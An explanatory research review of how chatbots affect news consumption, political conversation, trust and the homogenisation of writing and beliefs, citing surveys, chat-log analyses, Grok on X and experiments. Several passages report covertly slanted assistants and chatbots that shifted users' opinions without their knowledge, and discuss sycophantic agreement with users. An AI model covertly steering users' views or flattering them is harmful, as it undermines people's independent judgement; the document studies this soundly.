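Using chatbots for news is more common among young people and people with strong political views. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same annual report, 17% of the youngest age group use them this way, compared with 5% of the oldest. The figures are 16% for people who are very left-wing and 15% for those who are very right-wing, probably because people with strong politics follow the news more closely. If chatbots do moderate hardliners, as John Burn-Murdoch's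 simulation suggested, they are reaching a somewhat larger share of hardliners than of other people. But heavy news consumers also use many other sources, so any one chatbot answer may influence them less than it would someone who rarely follows politics.

### Trust before and after use

Across the 48 markets, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, while only about one in five trust the news they see on social media or get from chatbots. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. If a tenth of the population uses chatbots, the average is 0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17, or about 20%. The low overall figure for chatbots therefore mostly reflects the views of people who haven't tried them for news.

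People who distrust chatbots may avoid them, so this gap doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. The Reuters Institute finds that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, both across countries and among individuals. The institute suggests that people choose to ask a chatbot about the news but come across news on social media while doing something else.

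If that is right, distrust protects people less on a feed than with a chatbot. People who distrust chatbots usually don't ask them questions, so the answers mostly reach people who are already inclined to believe them. But someone who distrusts her feed still sees the stranger's post about vitamin D at lunch. AI search summaries are more like a feed, because they appear whether or not the reader wanted them.

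An experiment described in the University of Florida's *New study suggests that perceptions of trust may be shaped* (2026) also found a gap between trust and behaviour. About 250 people used a mock news site that recommended stories in the name of editors, friends or an algorithm. They trusted the editors most to select news, but they engaged more with the stories the algorithm recommended and scrutinised them less before interacting with them.

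Reported trust also depends on what the survey asks. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 25% of Americans trust most news most of the time. Pew Research Center's *Young Adults and the Future of News* reports that 56% have "a lot of or some trust" in information from national news organisations. Pew's question is easier to say yes to, and it asks about national organisations instead of news in general. Figures for chatbots and feeds are comparable only when they come from the same survey, as in the table.

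Of people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% also ask whether a news source is reliable. Asking about reliability ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. Feeds still left users to judge sources themselves. A reader who asks a chatbot whether a website is honest hands over that judgement too, though she may get a better one than she could make alone.

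### Whether readers open the sources

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% of those who get news through search engines and 36% of those who get it on social media. Going by these answers, chatbots do little to discourage people from checking.

Browsing records show far less clicking. In the Pew study of Google searches, people clicked a link inside the AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages that had one. The difference could partly reflect who was studied, since the survey result concerns keen news readers using separate chatbot products, while Pew's covers every kind of Google search. Someone who looks up the boiling point of sugar, for example, has no reason to open a source. But the gap is so large that people probably also overestimate how often they click,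 and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible.

About 51% of people who click through to a story from a chatbot want more detail, compared with about 60% of those who click through from search engines or social media. People coming from chatbots are more likely to want to verify the story or learn about its source. A chatbot's answer may satisfy their curiosity about a story but leave some doubt about whether it is true.

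Publishers' traffic figures don't depend on anyone's memory. The analytics company Chartbeat, cited by the Reuters Institute, found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. The drop is consistent with AI summaries replacing visits, but it is weak evidence of that, because Google changed other things during that year and people under 35 became slightly less likely to reach news through search.

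### What political conversations contain

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) is the largest study of politics in real chatbot conversations. It covers 4.3 million conversations between 2023 and 2025 from three public collections. One of these is a later, larger version of the WildChat data that Qiu and colleagues used to look for lock-in.

| Collection | Where the conversations come from | Conversations | Political | Political conversations in which the user takes a position |
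|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to the release of their data | 3,176,122 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | A website for comparing models | 991,075 | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| ShareChat | Conversations that users made public through share links | 129,337 | 18.7% | 27.8% |

Zu counts a message as political if it concerns real public power or governing. This covers elections, laws, wars and taxes, as well as practical matters such as how to claim a benefit or complain to a government agency. Office politics and fiction don't count. A conversation is political if the user sends at least one political message, and 3.9% of all conversations meet this definition.

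A language model did the sorting, and human coders checked 3,000 of its decisions. The coders agreed with 77% of its "political" labels, and the model caught 92% of the messages they considered political. If those rates held for whole conversations, the true share would be about 3.9% × 0.77 ÷ 0.92, or a little over 3%. This correction is rough because political messages made up more than 40% of the checked sample, far more than in the full collections.

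Even if only a small share of chatbot messages are political, the total can be large. Zu cites OpenAI's figures for July 2025, when about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. If 2% of those messages were political, that would be 360 million a week, or about one for every two users. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users. But politics seldom comes up for any one person, which fits the eight-week experiment, where the covert chatbot had trouble finding an opening to mention basic income.

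Most political messages to chatbots ask for information or help with a task. Of 248,935 such messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9.4% offered an opinion or argued. Government services made up nearly 19% of the political conversations in WildChat, and elections less than 5%.

The broad definition partly explains this result, since it includes practical tasks such as tax forms, about which people rarely express feelings to a chatbot. But when Zu removed government services, document work and legal help, opinions and arguments still accounted for only 11.6% of the remaining messages. Zu attributes this to the lack of an audience in a private chat. Posting an angry opinion on X may win likes and allies, but typing it to a chatbot gets only a reply, so users have more to gain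 from asking for an explanation or a draft. Opinion and argument made up 25% of political messages in ShareChat's shared conversations, which fits this explanation, although people may also just choose to share their more opinionated conversations.

A request for information can also contain an opinion. "Why does the government waste so much on foreign aid?" shows that the writer thinks the government spends too much on foreign aid. Such messages are hard to sort, and the model and the human coders chose the same purpose for only 64% of them. The real share of opinionated messages could therefore be noticeably higher than 9.4%.

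These conversations are practical, but they can still harm public opinion. Nearly two thirds of political messages ask for information, and the experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a hidden slant influences people most when they ask about the subject themselves.

In WildChat, 12.4% of conversations with eleven or more user messages are political, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Zu interprets this as a sign that people bring politics to chatbots as a problem to work through. The counting rule could explain the difference just as well, because longer conversations have more chances to include a political message. If every message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, the chance that at least one of eleven was political would be 1 − 0.974¹¹, or 25%, about twice the share Zu found.

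The share of conversations about politics also varies by region, from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. People may turn to chatbots where political information is scarce or censored, or the few people who use chatbots in some places may be unusually political or well educated.

### The night of an election result

Zu compared WildChat conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 American presidential election for Donald Trump. After the call, the share of Americans' conversations that were political rose by 3.9 percentage points, and the share of those political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points. Emotionally charged language also became more common. People outside the United States asked about politics more often too, but they did not become measurably more opinionated.

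The increase in opinions was just as large in political conversations that weren't about the election, so it didn't come only from people commenting on the result. It also appeared when Zu moved the cutoff six hours earlier, which suggests that the whole night of results caused it, not the announcement itself. The method compares conversations rather than following individuals, so the people who used the chatbot that night may have been more opinionated than its usual users. Either way, users expressed more opinions to chatbots when emotions were high, and a habit of agreeing with the user could do more harm than usual at such a time.

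Zu classified only what users wrote, so the study can't show how the chatbots answered. Even complete transcripts would reveal little about belief. If a man asks what a ballot measure would do, reads the answer and closes the window, the transcript is the same whether he changed his mind or dismissed the answer. Such records can show what people ask for, but researchers have to ask users what they concluded from the answers.

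### Grok in arguments on X

On X, anyone can call the chatbot Grok into a public thread by writing "@grok" in a post. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 English-language examples between 15 August and 17 November 2025 for *Grok in the Wild*. Users called Grok more than 7 million times in the last week of August, though that was an unusually busy week. Grok answered about 62% of calls over the whole period.

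The researchers used Google's Gemini models to sort the exchanges, some of which fell into several categories. About 51% sought information, 21.7% asked Grok to check a fact, 18.9% asked it to support the user's argument and 13.5% were debates with Grok. Around 37% of the conversations were about politics. That isn't strictly comparable with Zu's 3.9%, because the definitions differ, but such a large difference supports the idea that people discuss politics more when they have an audience.

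Mei and colleagues also assigned each exchange one role for Grok:

- In 19.4% it was an advocate, which a user called on for support. One user repeatedly asked for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid-19, and used the lists to make a point in public.
- In 12.2% it was an adversary that disagreed with the user, sometimes at length.
- In 11.2% it decided a disputed question, such as whether a rumour that Trump had died in office was true.

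Together these made up 42.8% of exchanges. Simple requests for information were the largest single group, at 34.6%, and requests for advice were under 1%.

The researchers' impression from reading the conversations was that Grok showed little sycophancy, but they did not measure this against known answers. Grok often defended its answers with phrases like "I stand by the facts", although it apologised and changed its view when it said it had relied on a biased source. Public threads may discourage flattery, since a reply that pleases one side annoys the other. Users could still steer Grok through their choice of questions. One asked it to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to the people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.

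Most of Grok's replies on X reach few people. Half had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of about 39,000. People tend to call on Grok deep in a thread, hours after most readers have left. This weakens, but doesn't eliminate, Matthew Kirschenbaum's worry that its replies spread across X like ordinary posts. A few replies did much better than the rest, which raised the average to 147 views. Grok posted about 8,500 replies an hour in English, so together they drew roughly 30 million views a day.

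It is harder to say whether partisans accept Grok's verdicts. The researchers grouped users by their profile descriptions. In the "Patriotism and Conservatism" group, Grok was an advocate in 30.5% of exchanges and an adversary in 16.9%, both well above average. These conservatives evidently kept asking Grok to back them, but they also kept arguing with it. Some users accused it of left-wing bias or of repeating the mainstream media, often after it had rejected a conspiracy theory. The data would not include anyone who had stopped consulting Grok.

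No one answered 56.9% of Grok's replies, so most of its verdicts left no argument to examine and no sign of whether the person who asked was convinced. Mei and colleagues also did not compare Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, so their figures measure how much people use Grok to settle disputes but not how often it settles them correctly.

### Time on social media and belief in false claims

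Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used two panel studies to test whether people who spend more time on feeds become worse at telling true claims from false ones. One ran through the 2020 American election, with five surveys about two weeks apart. The other covered the Covid-19 pandemic from December 2020 to June 2021, with seven monthly surveys. Software on participants' phones and computers recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram and provided usable data for 624 people in the first panel and 1,010 in the second.

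Before each survey, the researchers found the news stories that had recently drawn the most engagement on social media. They turned the central claims of some true and some false stories into short statements, and participants rated how true each statement was. The researchers used these ratings to score how well each participant told true statements from false ones, from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), where guessing would give 0.5. The average score was about 0.75.

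They then compared people with one another and with themselves at different times. For example, they could check whether a woman's score fell when her Facebook use rose from ten minutes a day before one survey to an hour a day before the next. Comparing her with herself removes the influence of anything stable about her, such as her schooling or her party.

People's scores had no statistically significant link with their recorded use of any of the four platforms, whether measured by time spent, number of visits or number of different hours in which they visited. Whether they called the platform their most important source of news also made no difference, and the researchers found no consistent pattern by political ideology.

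The few significant links all involved self-reported use, not tracked use. People who reported more use of YouTube scored slightly higher in both panels, and people who reported more use of Twitter did so in the Covid-19 panel, by about 0.01 for each step up in reported use. Li and colleagues suspect that these links come from known errors in how people report their social media use, though the tracking software may also have missed some devices. Researchers using only the survey might have concluded that YouTube makes people better informed.

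Earlier panels gave similar results. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans, but found no overall effect on beliefs about campaign issues in 2016. Garrett also worked on the 2026 study.

Unlike an experiment, a panel can't fully separate the effect of Facebook from other changes that happen at the same time. A frightening week of news, for example, might lead someone to use Facebook more and also to read the newspaper more carefully, and the careful reading could hide harm from the extra Facebook use. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook knew less of the news but became modestly less likely to believe three false claims. A panel could easily miss an effect that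 small.

The panels also measured how long people spent on each platform but not what they saw there, so an hour of cooking videos counted the same as an hour of posts about stolen ballots. Earlier research found that a small number of people see most of the false stories online, so those people's scores could fall while the average user's stayed the same. Like the feed experiments, the panels would also miss any lasting effect of a person's earlier years on a platform.

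## Studies of whether people who use the same models write and think alike

To find out whether people who use the same chatbot come to resemble one another, researchers look for homogenisation, a loss of variety across people in what they read, write or believe. Surveys and chat logs can't show whether this happens.

Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot for a post about vitamin D. It may give them much the same draft, which is a loss of variety in model outputs. If they edit the drafts heavily, their own writing may still vary. If they don't, their friends will see similar posts, so even people who never use a chatbot will read less varied information. Their beliefs may still differ, because people don't believe everything they read. Most of the worry is about beliefs, but researchers have studied outputs and writing much more because text is easier to collect.

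### How to measure variety

The usual measure is the average similarity between pairs of texts. In a simple version, a program counts the words that two texts share. If neither text repeats a word, their cosine similarity is:

similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in one text × words in the other)

"Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share three of their four words, so they score 3 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 0.75. "Hours flow like water" shares no words with either, so it scores 0 with each. The average over the three pairs is 0.25.

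Counting shared words gives the river and the thief a high score, 0.75, although they are different ideas, and gives the river and the flowing hours zero, although they are nearly the same idea. Researchers therefore often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings mostly correct the score for the second pair, but they can still score the first pair too high because they also reflect subject, format and tone.

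Researchers can also sort texts by their main idea and calculate an effective number of ideas. Two ideas that appear equally often count as 2, while two with a 90/10 split count as about 1.4.

### How alike the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions from real users to 25 models, all now old, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. The average similarity between a model's own answers to a question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen, both from the same company, gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

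As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to different questions, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is very low. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and usually a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same question, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

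The two teams also disagree about the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found the river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The rest were spread across rarer metaphors. This corrects the original description, but the answers were still very similar, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

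People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people. Pairs of people scored 65.7 out of 100 for similarity, and 245 of 253 pairs of models scored higher. The other eight pairs all included one of two tiny models that became incoherent outside English.

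A common chatbot style could account for part of that gap, but it less easily explains a result cited in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026). Models solved puzzles that each had three to eight correct solutions, and their solutions were less varied than people's and more alike from one model to another.

Training may contribute to the similarity of chatbots' answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set and found that raters often disagreed about which was better. Reward models, which score answers during training, matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest, it will train the chatbot to keep giving that one.

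### Stories and essays written with AI

In an early writing experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could get one opening idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

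Access to five AI ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness, which included how publishable the story seemed, by 9%. Nearly all of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test. But stories by people with access to AI ideas were also more similar to one another. Similarity rose by 0.87 points out of 100 with one idea and 0.72 with five, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores in the group without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while readers as a group get a narrower set of stories.

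In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether AI also reduces differences between groups. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. For about half of them, GPT-4o suggested ways to finish their sentences as they wrote. Its first suggestions were usually pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

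Average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Similarity also rose within each country. AI moved Indians' writing closer to the way Americans write unaided than it moved Americans' writing toward the way Indians write unaided. One Indian participant writing without AI described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps, while another who used AI described a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

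The leave request is the most interesting task because it gave people little reason to mention anything Indian or American. A program trained to guess the writer's country from these emails was right 82.9% of the time when they were written without AI and 60% when they were written with it. The samples were small, though, and the statistical test on similarity treated nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people, so the result is less certain than its p-value implies.

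### Papers, code, grants and podcasts

Outside experiments, people can rewrite a model's suggestions, and they have their own reasons to write differently from others. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction between 1982 and 2026. Vocabulary became more varied after chatbots arrived. Papers shared more phrases for a while, but the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had disappeared by 2026. The use of words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then declined. The conference has grown enormously, so new authors and subjects could be hiding some homogenisation.

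*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that software has become worse at guessing scientists' native languages from their academic English, by 10 to 12 points on a standard accuracy score. Most of the drop came before language models, around when machine translation improved in 2016, so this trend also began too early to blame on chatbots. The drop after language models arrived was not statistically significant.

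Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to machine-learning contests on Kaggle. Many programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers have long liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among entries with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 92% in May 2026. Entries also became more alike in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar their overall approaches were.

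Burtch attributes the difference to people delegating some choices and keeping others. A contestant tells the AI which method to use but doesn't care about the random seed, so the AI's defaults spread only where nobody has a preference. This explanation seems right, but the evidence on approaches is weaker than the evidence on wording. On one of Burtch's two measures, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that variety in approaches fell as fast as variety in wording. Contests with more AI-written code also had somewhat more similar approaches, though the link was only half as strong as for wording.

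Ideas may be converging in science funding. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) compared summaries of American research grants with summaries of grants funded the year before. Awards with heavy signs of AI use ranked four to five percentile points lower for distinctiveness than awards with few signs. Having a model rewrite the summaries barely changed their distinctiveness, so polished prose alone doesn't explain the gap. But the gap may exist because scientists with conventional projects use AI more.

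Spoken language is a useful check because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, measured how often words that ChatGPT overuses came up in unscripted podcasts. They used other words that had previously followed similar trends to estimate how often these words would have come up without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate in the second year after ChatGPT's release, then fell to 15% below it. Newer models use the word less, and people had begun to mock it as a sign of AI. Other words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed common. A second analysis, of 22 million words of podcast speech, found the same convergence, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal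 Model?* (2026).

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that said, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People pick up words from each other in the same way, but no person talks with hundreds of millions of others, as a chatbot now does. Someone who picks up a chatbot's words, such as "delve", has not necessarily changed any beliefs.

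### What ends up on the web

People who avoid chatbots still read what others produce with them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from a sample of more than 5 million pages that nearly a quarter contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Such text is most common on the web's least central pages and rarest on its most central ones. It probably makes up less than a quarter of what people read, since they presumably spend more time on well-connected sites.

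This figure shows who wrote the pages but not how similar the pages are. Kirsten and colleagues' comparison with Google results is more direct evidence on variety. In it, AI answers covered about as many ideas as the Google results but usually didn't show where pages disagreed.

### Writing assistants that change opinions

Writing about an issue can change what people think of it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans answered a mock Reddit post asking whether social media is good for society. Two thirds had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or bad, without telling the participants.

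People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The standardised effects were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Only 10% of people who already agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who didn't, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

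*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

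Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. This evidence is weaker, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways. In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with an assistant moved towards its side from the opinions they had given weeks earlier, while the control group did not. About three quarters of those with an assistant called it "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

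The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warnings have worked better in conversations. Orchinik and Rand's notice roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar pattern when ChatGPT argued for the views of academic economists. Perhaps people discount an argument more easily when it clearly comes from someone else than when it appears in the middle of their own sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. The experiments also did not test how long the shift lasts.

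These experiments show that an assistant can move people's opinions, but not that it makes them more alike. Suppose two people rate a policy at 2 and 4 out of 5, and a slanted assistant moves each of them up by half a point. They end up at 2.5 and 4.5, as far apart as before. If the assistant moves each of them a fifth of the way towards 5 instead, they end up at 2.6 and 4.2, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. We can't tell these cases apart from the average shift alone. The researchers also made their assistants much more one-sided than most commercial models are on most subjects. No experiment here has shown that people who use the same ordinary chatbot for months come to hold more similar beliefs.

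### Sorting people into groups

A feed can make people more alike and less alike at the same time. The similarity scores below are made up for an example in which four people, two supporters of each of two parties, write about immigration.

| | Same party | Different parties | Average over all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After a feed that sorts people by politics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
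| After they all use one chatbot | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The feed makes each party more uniform, but average similarity across all pairs falls because four of the six pairs cross party lines. Someone looking only at that average would conclude that the feed had increased variety. Researchers comparing feeds with chatbots therefore need to measure similarity both within and between groups, as Agarwal and colleagues did for Indians and Americans. Both kinds of similarity rose in their experiment, as in the chatbot row.

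Real feeds don't always sort people this neatly. Chatbots could also produce the same pattern as feeds if each party came to prefer its own model, or if models with long memories agreed with their users. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to a feed or a chatbot and run the same test of variety on both groups.

### When agreement is a gain

If a thousand people ask whether vitamin D prevents colds, it is good for them all to get the answer that best fits the trials, even in identical words. A feed that shows half of them posts claiming that doctors are hiding a cure offers more variety but is worse. Giving everyone the same answer is dangerous when that answer is wrong, because they can all end up with the same false belief.

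Whether the government should add vitamin D to milk is partly a question of values. If a chatbot gives everyone the same recommendation and they adopt it, one set of values replaces many without any new evidence to justify the change.

Variety is also valuable when nobody knows the answer yet. If every scientist asks a chatbot why the vitamin D trials disagree and then investigates the most likely explanation, the others go untested. Each choice is reasonable, but the field would learn more if some scientists tested less likely explanations. A small loss of distinctiveness in research grants could therefore matter more than the near-universal use of 42 as a random seed, which usually does no harm.

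Tests of similarity between models rarely show whether answers are alike because they are accurate or because they lack originality. Jiang and colleagues sorted short messages from real users into 26,070 that allowed several good answers and 8,817 that had only one. But the first group includes requests to explain a concept, where answers can differ in wording but should agree on the facts. A high similarity score on those requests could reflect accuracy as much as a lack of originality.

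### Getting variety back

Asking models for more varied answers helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor on 15 models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to avoid whatever most models would write. All five made the answers more varied on most measures based on embeddings. With the best rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and they could classify fewer of the answers. Some of the extra variety may therefore be in the wording rather than the ideas.

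Teaching materials show the same limits. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that asking leading models for diversity made their materials 28% less similar as measured by embeddings and 34% less similar as measured by shared wording. The materials were still 27% and 66% more uniform, respectively, than those written by people.

Switching between models is a limited remedy because different models give such similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' rewordings also did more to vary each model's own answers than to increase the differences between models. An alternative is to have one model reason in several languages before it answers in English. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this made the English answers more varied, especially with languages that the model processed internally in ways least like English.

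Most users won't reword their requests to get an unusual answer, and someone who wants one good metaphor has no reason to care that many other people got the same one. Companies could add instructions to their system prompts asking for unusual answers, but they would need to apply them to requests for things like metaphors and research ideas, and not to questions like the dose of a medicine.

Writers can also write down their own thoughts before asking AI for help. Naaman told Science News that he does this so that he at least knows the seed of the idea is his. His practice fits Burtch's finding that the choices people make for themselves stay varied, but none of these experiments tested whether writing first protects people's opinions from AI's influence.
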